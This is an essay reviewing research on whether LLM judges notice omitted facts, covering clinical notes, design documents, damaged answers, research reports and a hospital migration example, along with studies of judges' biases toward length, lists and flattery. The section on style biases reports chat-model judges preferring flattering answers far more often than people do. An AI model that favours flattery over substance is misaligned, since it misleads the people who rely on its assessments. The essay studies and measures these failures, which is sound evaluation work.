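The panel establishes that the damaged note lacks the fact, at least where it belongs, but not that a clinician would think the note worse. The rubric defines a peripheral fact as one whose loss has no plausible consequence, and 39 of the 293 omission pairs lose one. In another 55 pairs, the removed fact is more important but is still restated elsewhere in the note. An ideal judge of overall quality that called all 94 of these pairs ties and ranked the rest as intended would have a paired accuracy of 84%.

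Fox and colleagues defend the restatement pairs by arguing that the surviving statement is usually in the wrong place. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, it is under a different heading from the deleted one. A doctor who checks only the allergy section would miss an allergy mentioned only in the plan. But in 37 of the 61 pairs, the statement is in the assessment and plan, where a doctor who reads the whole note would find it. The team names the lack of independent clinicians' judgements on the omission pairs as its main unresolved question. A low score on restatements is therefore weak evidence against a judge, much weaker than a low score on complete removals of critical facts.

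### What the judges noticed

The main experiment varied three features of a judge. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported everything in the note (faithfulness), or also whether the note left out anything important (completeness). It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers averaged after trimming the extremes. All eight combinations used the same GPT-family model, which answered without reasoning first.

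Each judge read the transcript with only one version of the note at a time. The team then computed paired accuracy by comparing the two versions' scores. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge flagged notes with an omission and how often it flagged clean ones.

| What the judge checked, and how it answered | Paired accuracy, commissions | Paired accuracy, omissions | Omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
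|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness, yes/no, eight times | 90.4% | 50.9% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness, score, once | 91.1% | 54.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness, score, eight times | 94.4% | 58.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both, yes/no, once | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both, yes/no, eight times | 86.9% | 59.1% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both, score, once | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
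| Both, score, eight times | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge did far better on commissions than on omissions. The faithfulness judges' low figures are unsurprising because they were not asked about missing facts. The four judges that also checked completeness are the fairer test, and the best of them ranked only 63.4% of the omission pairs as intended.

Most of the failures were ties. When asked once, the judge that scored both qualities gave the clean note a higher score than the damaged one in 27% of omission pairs, the same score in 63%, and a lower score in about 10%. When it was asked eight times, the figures were 43%, 41% and about 16%. Asking eight times broke many ties, but when the two scores differed, the judge was still right about 73% of the time.

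The best judge was more accurate when less of the fact remained. Its paired accuracy was 69.0% for complete removals, 60.7% when a fragment survived and 52.6% for restatements. The fact's importance made less difference. Accuracy was 68.3% for critical facts, 58.6% for supporting ones and 56.8% for peripheral ones. Doubtful labels may explain the results for restatements and peripheral facts, but they cannot easily explain why the judge missed so many complete removals.

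All the commission pairs came from the earlier build, so a difference in construction could have contributed to the gap between commissions and omissions. When Fox and colleagues used only the 185 newly built omission pairs, the best judge's gap widened from 30.5 to 32.9 points. The same judge scored 82.7% on a separate collection of clinical texts with physician-labelled errors, none of them omissions. Composo's production judge scored 88.6% on commissions and 51.8% on omissions. Two of the designs, run on a Gemini model, scored 95% to 96% on commissions and 55% to 68% on omissions.

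Always picking the longer text would give a perfect score on the 185 newly built omission pairs, but the best judge scored only 61.0%. Judges this close to 50% cannot have been relying on length to choose. They may still prefer longer texts in general, because they saw one note at a time, and removing one sentence from a full note may be too small a change to affect a score out of 10. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, by contrast, saw whole answers together, and one was usually written in greater depth.

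### One note without its twin

A clinic has only one version of each note, so a judge must decide whether to flag it without seeing a clean version. A useful measure therefore compares the share of notes with omissions that the judge flags with the share of clean notes it flags by mistake. The two yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged just over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best scoring judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. Fox and colleagues count a judge as usable only if it flags at most 10% of clean notes and a clearly higher share of notes with omissions, and none of the eight judges qualified. The Gemini model did better with one of its two designs, which flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with omissions and at most 4% of the clean ones.

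A judge can rank pairs well and still be useless on single notes. One simple method lists about 62 facts from the transcript and calculates how many the note covers. It ranked 81.7% of the omission pairs as intended, because the damaged note usually covers slightly fewer facts than the clean one. But it flagged any note that left out a listed fact, and real notes rarely include them all, so it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. A better threshold helps only somewhat, because coverage varies between consultations. A thorough note with one omission can cover a larger share of its list than a clean but concise note covers of its own.

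### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

A commission leaves a false sentence in the note that the judge can check against the transcript, while an omission leaves no sentence to check. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, found a similar gap in a much simpler task, where the model gets the original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing and has to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub.

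They scored the answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed lines that really were missing) and recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed). The best of the 14 models averaged 71.2%. Three of the models also had to find lines that the researchers had inserted. On poems, these three scored about 99.5% for insertions but 30% to 74% for omissions. On code, they scored at least 86% for insertions and 29% to 36% for omissions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

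Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. Leaving out a scaling constant, the model gives position j in the text the weight

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ),

where the vector q represents the information sought and kⱼ, the *key*, represents what position j offers. The sum runs only over text that is present. A deleted line has no key in the copy, so no weight can fall on it. When the researchers put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

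The marker result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows where to look. The missing line still has a key in the original text, so a model could find the omission by going through the original line by line and checking whether each line is present in the copy. The low scores suggest that models often don't do this reliably.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, describe a limit on any reviewer, human or machine. Suppose a reviewer checks an answer key that should list every word with a certain meaning, and can tell without error whether any given word belongs. The reviewer can expose a wrong word with one check, but has to think of a missing word before checking it. If the key omits a word that the reviewer never thinks of, the reviewer sees exactly what they would see if that word did not belong, and so cannot know whether the key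 is complete.

Chen and colleagues gave models answer keys with either two wrong words added or two correct words removed, and asked the models to repair them. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A 72-billion-parameter model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that was already correct.

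A further experiment used lists of 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". The reviewer, GPT-5.1, could see all 15 words, so it didn't have to think of candidates. It added a missing word in 63.6% of cases where one was due, but it also added words to 54.4% of the keys that needed none. The 95% interval for this 9.2-point difference includes zero. For wrong words, the corresponding difference was 30.3 points, clearly above zero. A lack of candidates can't explain the weaker result for missing words, so GPT-5.1 apparently didn't check all the words it could see.

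The judges of clinical notes were in a similar position. They could learn that the patient had mentioned an allergy only from the transcript. Even with the transcript, a judge asked "is anything missing?" might not check every fact in it. The panel that verified the deletions had an easier task because it knew which fact to look for.

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

In most of the changes they tried first, Fox and colleagues still asked the judge the same open question. Composo's production prompt contained a line saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line lowered paired accuracy on omissions from 51.8% to 50.5%. Replacing it with an explicit instruction to report omissions raised accuracy to 55.6% and increased the share of omissions flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of the clean notes.

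GEPA, an automatic optimiser that rewrites a prompt using a description of the prompt's mistakes, did no better. One of its prompts scored 5.2 points higher than the original in paired accuracy on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

Two methods that list the facts before checking the note did much better. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls:

1. One call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
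2. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. Further calls decide for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. A rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second method is a prompt from an earlier GEPA search that tells the judge to do the same listing and checking in a single call. The team let the model reason before answering and flagged every note that scored below 10 out of 10.

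| Method | Paired accuracy, omissions | Paired accuracy, commissions | Omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 63.4% | 93.9% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple fact coverage | 81.7% | 66.5% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline | 79.5% | 66.1% | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| GEPA prompt with reasoning | 67.0% | 97.8% | 36.9% | 6.2% |

In a batch of 1,000 notes like these, 300 of them with an omission, the pipeline would correctly flag about 74 and wrongly flag 19. The GEPA prompt would correctly flag about 111 and wrongly flag 43. Both would miss most omissions. They did better on critical facts, where the pipeline flagged 39.7% and the GEPA prompt 58.9%. The pipeline missed all 57 restatements, and the GEPA prompt missed all but four.

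The GEPA prompt ranks pairs less accurately than the pipeline but flags more of the single notes, so a clinic that mainly wanted to catch omissions would choose the wrong method if it looked only at paired accuracy. The pipeline also names the missing fact, so the doctor can check it without rereading the whole transcript. But the pipeline costs about $0.45 per note, ten times as much as the prompt, and it needs a separate check for false statements, because an invented symptom doesn't reduce the number of real facts the note covers.

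How the pipeline combines its verdicts on individual facts also affects how many omissions it catches. With about 38 facts on the list, one omission lowers average coverage by only two or three points, which ordinary variation between notes easily hides. On a subset of 47 consultations, flagging notes by average coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions. Using the same verdicts to flag any note missing a critical fact caught 20.6%, and both rules flagged 2.1% of the clean notes. On the full set, extending the second rule to supporting facts caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, since good notes often leave out supporting facts.

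Another experiment on the same subset measured the effect of the list separately from the effect of checking each fact. A judge that gave the whole note a single score had a paired accuracy of 57.0%. Giving it the pipeline's list of facts raised this to 63.4%. A simpler version of the pipeline, which made its own similar list and returned a verdict on each fact, reached 78.6%. The list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

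One objection is that the pipeline repeats the procedure that built the pairs. The clean notes were complete according to a model's list of facts, so a judge that makes a similar list may have an advantage it wouldn't have elsewhere. The team replies that the simple coverage method did equally well on pairs, even though it used its own prompts and a different model to list the facts. That answers the concern about shared prompts and models, but not the broader objection, because this method also lists facts from the transcript.

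The team also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which. The physician sided with the pipeline every time, which would happen about once in 1,000 trials if each choice were a coin flip. But the physician was a co-author and had helped to design the instruments, so an outside clinician should repeat the test.

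The rules for flagging notes also need testing on new data. The team chose the pipeline's rule after seeing results on the subset of 47 consultations, and set the GEPA prompt's threshold from its first run on that subset. The pipeline flagged 27.8% of omissions outside the subset, so this result doesn't depend on the notes used to choose its rule.

### Judges with room to reason

The eight original judges had to answer without reasoning because the team wanted to match the cost and speed limits of evaluation in live products. This makes them weaker than judges that can reason first. On the subset of 47 consultations, a high reasoning allowance raised the plain judge that scored both qualities from 57.0% to 67.0% on omission pairs. A more elaborate hand-written judge, with eight worked examples, gained only 1.3 points.

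Reasoning brought the plain judge closer to the pipeline, but it still scored lower. Even with both the pipeline's list of facts and a high reasoning allowance, it reached 69.9%, compared with 78.6% for the simpler pipeline. Its accuracy on commissions also rose, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close. Restatements stayed close to 50%.

These results also change how to read the failed prompt searches. The instructions in GEPA's earlier winning prompt were to list all the facts first, but the judge had no room to write such a list during the search. With reasoning, the prompt's accuracy on pairs rose from 54.6% to 66.9%, making it the second of the two successful methods. The team didn't try a search that let the judge reason with every candidate prompt, which might find a better one. It also didn't test whether the plain judge, which reached the same paired accuracy with reasoning,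 would flag single notes equally well. The GEPA prompt's advantage may therefore come less from its wording than the comparison suggests.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning helps most when a model can apply a clear rule to each candidate. When GPT-5.1 had to list every word that satisfied a mechanical rule, reasoning raised its F1 from 67.3% to 97.6%. When it had to write tests for computer programs from a description, reasoning brought no improvement. Clinical notes probably lie between these two tasks, because the transcript gives the judge the candidate facts, but the judge must use judgement to decide which ones the note needs.

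### Do people miss omissions too?

Fox and colleagues didn't have clinicians review the same notes, but for comparison they cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. If the same is true of clinical notes, the large gap in detection rates between the two kinds of error is particular to model judges.

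That conclusion is tentative because the physicians reviewed short messages without the source document, while the models had a full transcript. The two best methods flagged 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions. These rates look similar to the physicians' rate, but the tasks differ too much to rank the methods against the physicians. Other published figures for human reviewers go as high as 92%, mostly on easier tasks. A direct comparison would give clinicians the same transcripts and notes as the models, include clean notes to measure false alarms, and limit clinicians to the time they would have at work.

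### From constructed notes to real ones

The team also ran three of its judges on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174. With its original rule, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others. The GEPA prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Both methods caught far more omissions than on the constructed pairs, but flagged too many of the other notes to be usable.

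Some of those apparent false alarms are probably real omissions. The clean twins had gone through a repair meant to make them complete, but the real notes had not, and the panel may have missed some omissions. The pipeline flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the constructed pairs.

After the team reset the threshold on the real notes, the GEPA prompt flagged 32.2% of those with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others. The best of the eight original judges, with its old threshold, flagged 29.9% and 9.8%. That judge had caught only 8.3% of the omissions in the constructed notes, so its result there greatly understated how well it did on real ones. This is probably partly because a constructed note lacks exactly one fact, while a real note with an omission often has other faults that can also lower its score.

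## Plans and design documents with a key decision removed

The judges of clinical notes could check each note against a transcript, but reviewers of a plan often have only the plan, because its authors settled the details in a meeting or in a chat with an AI model. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) measured how much such a conversation helps a reviewer find decisions missing from a software design.

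The Elephant-Goldfish Model is a workflow that Google released as a plugin for AI coding tools. A model works out a design with a developer in one long session, the "elephant". New sessions, the "goldfish", then review the design document without seeing that conversation. A goldfish can test whether a newcomer would understand the design, but it can't check whether the document matches what the developer and the model agreed.

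### Defects planted in 47 designs

Farrag had a model plant nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. Three were omissions, in which the model removed a decision but left in the part of the design that the decision affected. Three conflicted with the conversation, such as a command that expires after five minutes when the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The other three were defects that a careful reader could find in the document itself, such as a claim that the system emits ten events when the document lists twelve.

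A separate model session wrote both sides of each conversation, usually about 2,000 words in all. It stated every removed decision and violated requirement once, along with seven or eight other agreements that the document respected. Anthropic's Opus model then reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it. The table shows how often Opus reported each type of defect.

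| Defect | With the conversation | Document only |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% figure results from how the test was built, because Farrag had discarded every conflict that a trial reviewer could find from the document alone. Farrag did not filter the omissions this way. Including the conversation made no clear difference to the detection of visible defects, so the extra reading did not noticeably distract the reviewer. Even when Farrag lengthened the conversations for 15 documents to about 10,000 words, the reviewer found 92% of the omissions. The plugin's own five-stage review, which was given only the document, found 53.9% and took five times as long as a single review.

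Three model judges decided whether a reviewer's finding matched a planted defect. They recognised 3,362 of 3,384 findings that another model had written to match, and wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 sham defects. Correcting for these errors leaves a gap of 32.6 points on omissions, with an interval of 23.6 to 41.4. No independent person labelled the reviewers' findings. Models from the reviewer's family also prepared the materials, which may have made the omissions easier for the reviewer to find.

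### What gives a missing decision away

A reviewer who has only the altered document can often infer that a decision is missing, because one of the remaining components leaves a question open. For example, one design still required the software to log events, but the decision to turn off disk writes during tests had been removed. A reader who knows how developers test software may ask how the tests avoid writing to the disk and find no answer in the document.

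The wording of the request doesn't explain the result. Farrag's first prompt listed the kinds of defect to look for, but a later prompt without that list did just as well on omissions, at 62.9%. The number of findings may matter more. The document-only reviews averaged 23 findings each, and about 18 of those matched no planted defect. Some of the 18 may be real problems, and the low rate of credit for sham defects suggests that a long list doesn't often match a defect by luck. But the reviewers never read the intact documents, so we can't tell how many of the same questions they would have asked about those.

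Models do much worse when they may name only one gap. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of research methods, each with exactly one gap or ambiguity that would stop a programmer from building the method as intended. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 9.6% on gaps that had caused trouble in real projects and 12.2% on constructed ones. These scores required it to both find the gap and classify it correctly. When it only had to find the gap, it scored 40% on a sample of 50 real cases, still well below the human evaluators. The subject also differs from Farrag's, so the limit of one answer probably explains only part of the lower scores.

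Farrag's omissions varied widely in difficulty. Of the 141 removed decisions, the document-only reviewer found 79 in all three runs, 19 in some runs and 43 in none. Given the conversation, the same model found those 43 in 85% of its attempts. Choosing cases that one reviewer missed exaggerates the difference between the two reviewers, so Farrag also used two document-only runs to choose the cases and the third to measure that reviewer's performance on them. In the 140 comparisons where both selection runs had missed the decision, the third run found it 11 times and the reviewer with the conversation found it 121 times.

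A researcher could test judges by pairing each damaged design with its intact version. For the 79 omissions that the reviewer always found, a judge could rank the pair from the document alone. For many of the other 43, a judge without the conversation cannot know that anyone made the decision, and may prefer the intact design only because it contains more. The judge should therefore see the conversation, or a short record of what the participants agreed. Dropping the 43 would leave only pairs that one model already finds easy.

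Some decisions also depend on a project's history. *SpecBench* (2026) tests models on real proposals for changes to large software projects, and gives them the code and the discussions of earlier proposals because priorities differ between projects. Real defects may be harder to find than planted ones. Farrag included 11 documents that each had a defect developers later corrected, and the document-only reviewer found four of these defects.

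### Cutting a detail and smoothing the text

In Farrag's designs, the text around a missing decision often pointed to it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to hide the gap. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard requests, many about software or mathematics, and 250 requests for creative writing. For one of their four types of damage, the "crucial omission", they told Gemini 3 Flash to:

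1. find a detail without which the answer would not be correct, safe or functional
2. delete it completely
3. smooth the surrounding text or code so that the gap is not obvious
4. record what it removed and rate how hard the error is to spot.

In one example, an answer explains how to clear inactive accounts from a database with the command `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`. The damaged answer has only `DELETE FROM users`, which is valid but erases every account.

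Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the intact answer over the damaged one in 98.7% of side-by-side comparisons and called 0.2% ties, for a paired accuracy of 98.8%. The best judge of clinical notes reached only 63.4%, but it scored each version separately. A judge that sees two nearly identical answers together can find the one difference and judge whether it matters, but it can also just pick the longer answer.

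The judge's preference for the intact answer is weak evidence that it recognised the missing detail as crucial. Two annotators checked whether each of 96 damaged answers, covering all four types of damage, would misinform a user or lead to a wrong outcome. They said yes for 92.2% of the answers to hard requests but only 59.4% of those to creative requests. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about one damaged answer in seven was still acceptable. The judge almost always preferred the intact version, so its choices don't show which omissions were crucial. Those choices may still have been right, since an acceptable answer can be worse than the original.

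Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked models to improve the damaged answers to the hard requests without telling them what was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash restored the missing detail in 85.0% of cases, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B in 47.5%. When a simulated user complained briefly and gave the correction, these rates rose to 94.9% and 79.1%. On a smaller sample, telling Gemini only that the answer was wrong raised its rate from 84.0% to 90.2%.

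The repair rate probably overstates how often the models detected the gap. A model that rewrites the whole answer may include the necessary condition because it usually writes the command that way, without detecting that the old answer lacked it. Gemini 3 Flash had also made the cuts, so it was likely to treat the same details as necessary.

The revisions provided a harder comparison. In 205 pairs, covering all four types of damage, Gemini 3 Flash had repaired the answer when given the complaint but not without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the repaired answer in 54.6% of these pairs and called 6.3% ties, for a paired accuracy of about 58%. The selection made these cases difficult, because it included only answers the reviser had failed to fix unaided. The two revisions also differed in wording and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judge favoured stylistic improvements.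 The same judge had decided which revisions were repaired, but it could see the correction when it did so. A high score on comparing a text with its damaged copy therefore doesn't show that a judge could compare two separately written plans.

### Research reports with thinner coverage

Removing an explanation from a long report does subtler damage than removing a condition from a command. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) edited the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write long reports. In 28 of their pairs, the damaged report covers part of the question too thinly, and in another 28 it makes a claim without enough evidence. In 36 more, the damaged version omits evidence from the agent's working notes, and in 11 it drops a condition from one of the agent's searches. Two annotators checked that every damaged version contained the intended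 fault, that the original did not, and that the edit introduced no other serious fault.

One original passage explains where a method for estimating investment returns gets its starting estimates and how an investor's own views then change them. The damaged passage says only that the method combines the estimates with the views. Wang and colleagues wanted edits that a judge could not detect by length, but this one cuts the passage by more than half. A reader who wanted a quick overview might also prefer the shorter version.

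In another example, the editor replaced specific links between the United Nations' development goals with a vague statement that the research literature agrees that they are broadly connected. This statement is a new claim that could be wrong, so the edited text may contain an added error as well as an omission.

The judges scored each report separately, and Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the original scored higher. On the 58 pairs in which the worsened report had thin coverage or drifted off topic, the best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded in 43.1%, GPT-5.4 in 39.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 29.3%. These success rates count ties as failures, while paired accuracy gives them half credit, so GPT-OSS-120B's paired accuracy could be anywhere from 43%, if none of its failures were ties, to about 72%, if all of them were.

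Judges did better when they assessed one passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate across all kinds of report faults rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and missing evidence and thin coverage were among the faults that became easier to detect. This approach suits a passage that has become thinner, but it's less useful when the whole passage is missing, because the judge has nothing to assess.

### A hospital plan in four versions

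An invented example shows how much the details of a deletion matter. A hospital has an 800-word plan to move its patient records to a new system on a Saturday night. This 90-word passage explains how to return to the old system:

> If the new system fails on the night of the switch, the hospital will return to the old one. The old system will keep running until Friday, and an hourly copy will carry new entries back to it. The chief nurse and the head of IT will decide by 04:00, because the return takes four hours and the morning medication round starts at 08:00. Before the switch, every ward will print its current drug charts. After a return, staff will re-enter by hand any orders placed since the last copy.

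About 30 words in later parts of the plan refer to this passage. The timetable has a "04:00 decision", the budget covers five more days of the old system, and the staff list includes a person in charge of the return. A researcher makes three damaged versions and asks a judge to compare each with the intact plan.

| Version | Words | What a judge could use besides the missing substance |
|---|---|---|
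| Intact | 800 | – |
| Passage deleted | 710 | Shorter text, references to a procedure that isn't there |
| Passage and later references deleted, text smoothed | 680 | Shorter text |
| Passage replaced by minor detail | 800 | The same stray references, 90 words that seem out of place |

If only the passage is deleted, a judge can pick the intact plan because it is longer or because the damaged one looks carelessly edited, without understanding why a hospital needs a rollback procedure. The leftover references also make the damage less severe, because a reader who sees the 04:00 decision and the extra five days can work out part of the procedure.

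Deleting the references as well removes those clues but makes the difference in length larger. A judge that ignores length has to know that moves of this kind can fail and notice that this plan doesn't say what happens if this one does. This version is also the most dangerous for the hospital, because nothing in it prompts the staff to ask. The smoothing needs a careful check, because it can add an error as well as hide the missing decision. If the editor tidies the timetable so that the old system shuts down on Saturday night, for example, the plan rules out a way back instead of just leaving it out.

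In the fourth version, the researcher replaces the removed decision with true but minor details, such as the room numbers for training and the colour of the support staff's badges. This keeps the two plans the same length, so a rule that picks the longer text can't separate them. But the judge can still use stray references to the removed decision, or mark the plan down for trivia.

A better pair would combine the last two versions by removing the passage and all references to it, then adding 120 words of minor detail. The researcher would also need a control pair, in which the same detail replaces 120 unimportant words of the intact plan. If a judge prefers the intact plan in 90% of the main pairs and 85% of the control pairs, most of its apparent success does not depend on the return procedure.

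### Would a competent reader decide differently?

These pairs have the right order only if the return procedure matters. A practical test is whether a competent reader would decide differently without it. Approval of the plan is a poor measure of this, because a hospital director who doesn't notice the gap will approve the damaged plan just as she would the intact one, even if the missing passage is crucial.

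The test should therefore have two parts. First, the researcher gives one group of readers the intact plan and another the smoothed version without the passage, and asks both what they would do if the wards couldn't open their drug charts at 03:30. Then the researcher tells the second group that their plan contains no way back and asks whether they would still approve it. The passage is crucial if most of the second group would act differently from the first group or would withdraw their approval.

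Ma and colleagues use a similar standard for research methods. A description isn't ready if two competent programmers could make materially different choices about the method and nothing shows which choice its author intended. They also had a model write programs from such descriptions. On 20 constructed cases, supplying the missing detail raised the share of programs that handled it as intended from 30% to 90%, and the share that passed all the prepared tests from 45% to 85%. Some programs passed every test and still used a different method, so the outcome measured has to be how the program handles the removed decision.

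Asking experts directly takes less work than running an experiment for every pair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked their annotators a good question, whether the damaged answer would lead a user to a wrong outcome. But the annotators also read a note on what the model had removed and why this was an error, and they could rely on the note if it convinced them. This probably made them too ready to say yes. A safer method is to show experts several passages from the intact plan, some of them unimportant, and ask which ones their decision depends on.

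The task also has to limit what counts as missing, since almost any plan could include one more precaution. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating grading criteria automatically, excludes caveats about actions or situations that the user never raised. The test in its prompt is whether the response would still answer the user's question correctly without the item. By that standard, a plan for Saturday's move needs a way to reverse it, but not a procedure for adding a second hospital next year.

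Competent readers often supply the missing point themselves, as Farrag's document-only reviewer and the models that repaired damaged answers show. But they may recognise that a plan needs a decision without knowing what was decided. An experienced IT manager will ask how the hospital can return to the old system, but she can't infer that the return takes four hours or that the chief nurse has a say. If every intended reader could supply these facts, the passage would not be crucial for them, and the pair should be dropped or kept for less expert readers. The researcher should therefore run the test on the kind of people who will use the plan, because a programmer may spot the missing condition in the database command at once, while a beginner may run the command and delete every account.

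Experts may also disagree about whether a passage matters, though disagreement was modest for research methods. Two researchers rated the gap as critical in 92% of the real cases and 94% of the constructed ones that Ma and colleagues showed them, and two other annotators, working separately, identified the same gap in about 85% of cases. The annotators' doubts about damaged creative writing suggest that agreement would be harder where a text has no clear purpose. Some disagreements come from different assumptions about the task. For example, one expert may assume that the supplier's contract already covers a return to the old system, and the researcher can settle that by stating in the task whether it does.

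Where experts still disagree, the researcher can set a threshold in advance, such as keeping a passage only if at least four of five experts call it crucial. Suppose each expert calls a truly crucial passage crucial 85% of the time and an unimportant one 30% of the time. If they judge independently, this rule keeps about 84% of the crucial passages and only 3% of the unimportant ones. Experts with the same training will share some mistakes, so the real rates would be worse. The rule also favours considerations that nearly every expert recognises, and a judge is likely to recognise those too. The remaining pairs would therefore have more reliable labels but would test less well how a judge handles an omission that only some specialists would notice.

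## Testing and correcting for length and style

In most constructed pairs, the better text is also longer or more polished, so a judge that relies on length or polish still scores well. An experimenter can detect this by making the worse text sound better. For *ReviewerGPT* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote ten pairs of paper abstracts in which one abstract was clearly superior, and GPT-4 made mistakes on six of them. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 12% to 74%, so it may have been no worse than a coin flip. Ten pairs are also too few to establish which features of the weaker abstracts caused the mistakes, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

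### One feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that language models tend to overuse: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a model rewrite an answer to each, exaggerating the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They paired the two rewrites. Any rewrite also changes small turns of phrase, so comparing a rewrite with the original answer would have mixed those changes with the feature being tested.

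A specific answer about the benefits of exercise, for example, is that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. The vague version contains more claims, but they are too general for anyone to call wrong.

Three people voted on each pair. The judges were four reward models and three chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs, so the 89.5% figure is weak evidence of bias. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models went against the majority vote in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The chat models preferred flattering answers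 in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the majority vote in 39.4% of cases.

A judge's strong preference for a feature is therefore a bias only if good readers don't share it. For four of the five features, the readers were people recruited online. Specialists might welcome technical terms that these readers found needless, so some of the disagreement between judges and readers about jargon may not be due to errors by the judges.

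The reward models probably learned these habits partly from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 of their training pairs where only one answer used lists, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so a mild tendency in the data had become much stronger in the models.

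### Can a program find the worse text by its style?

Rewriting texts in this way measures how a judge reacts to a cue. An experimenter with a finished set of pairs also needs to check whether it contains cues that reveal the order. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran two such checks on 2,830 pairs that test whether a judge can tell what a particular user wants.

Each question came with a list of points that the user cared about. Gemini 3 Flash was told to write one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated the first kind at 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5 on the user's points and the second at 1.44 to 1.49. The two kinds were only roughly equal in other respects, although Ma and colleagues describe them as equally good. On questions about society and culture, for instance, average helpfulness was 4.97 for the first kind and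 4.30 for the second.

A model that has to avoid a subject may also write in a different style. To check, Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on 80% of the users and tested them on the rest. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measures: number of tokens, number of sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation.

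| What the classifier saw | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five style counts | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Both classifiers averaged about 64%, but without a shortcut they would score about 50%, so the accuracies don't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their construction "introduces no exploitable stylistic shortcut". Real judges did about as well in the same analysis. Six reward models averaged between 59.5% and 68.0%, and three of them scored below both classifiers.

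The comparison may even flatter the judges. If the classifiers labelled one text at a time, as the description suggests, they had a harder task than a judge that compares two. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for better and worse texts, and are independent within a pair. If it labels single texts with accuracy a, its accuracy on pairs is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(a)),

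where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a = 0.64 this gives 0.69, slightly higher than any of the six reward models.

The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples which habits go with the better answers, whereas the reward models had no training on these pairs. So the results show that the texts contain a usable cue, but not that any judge used it.

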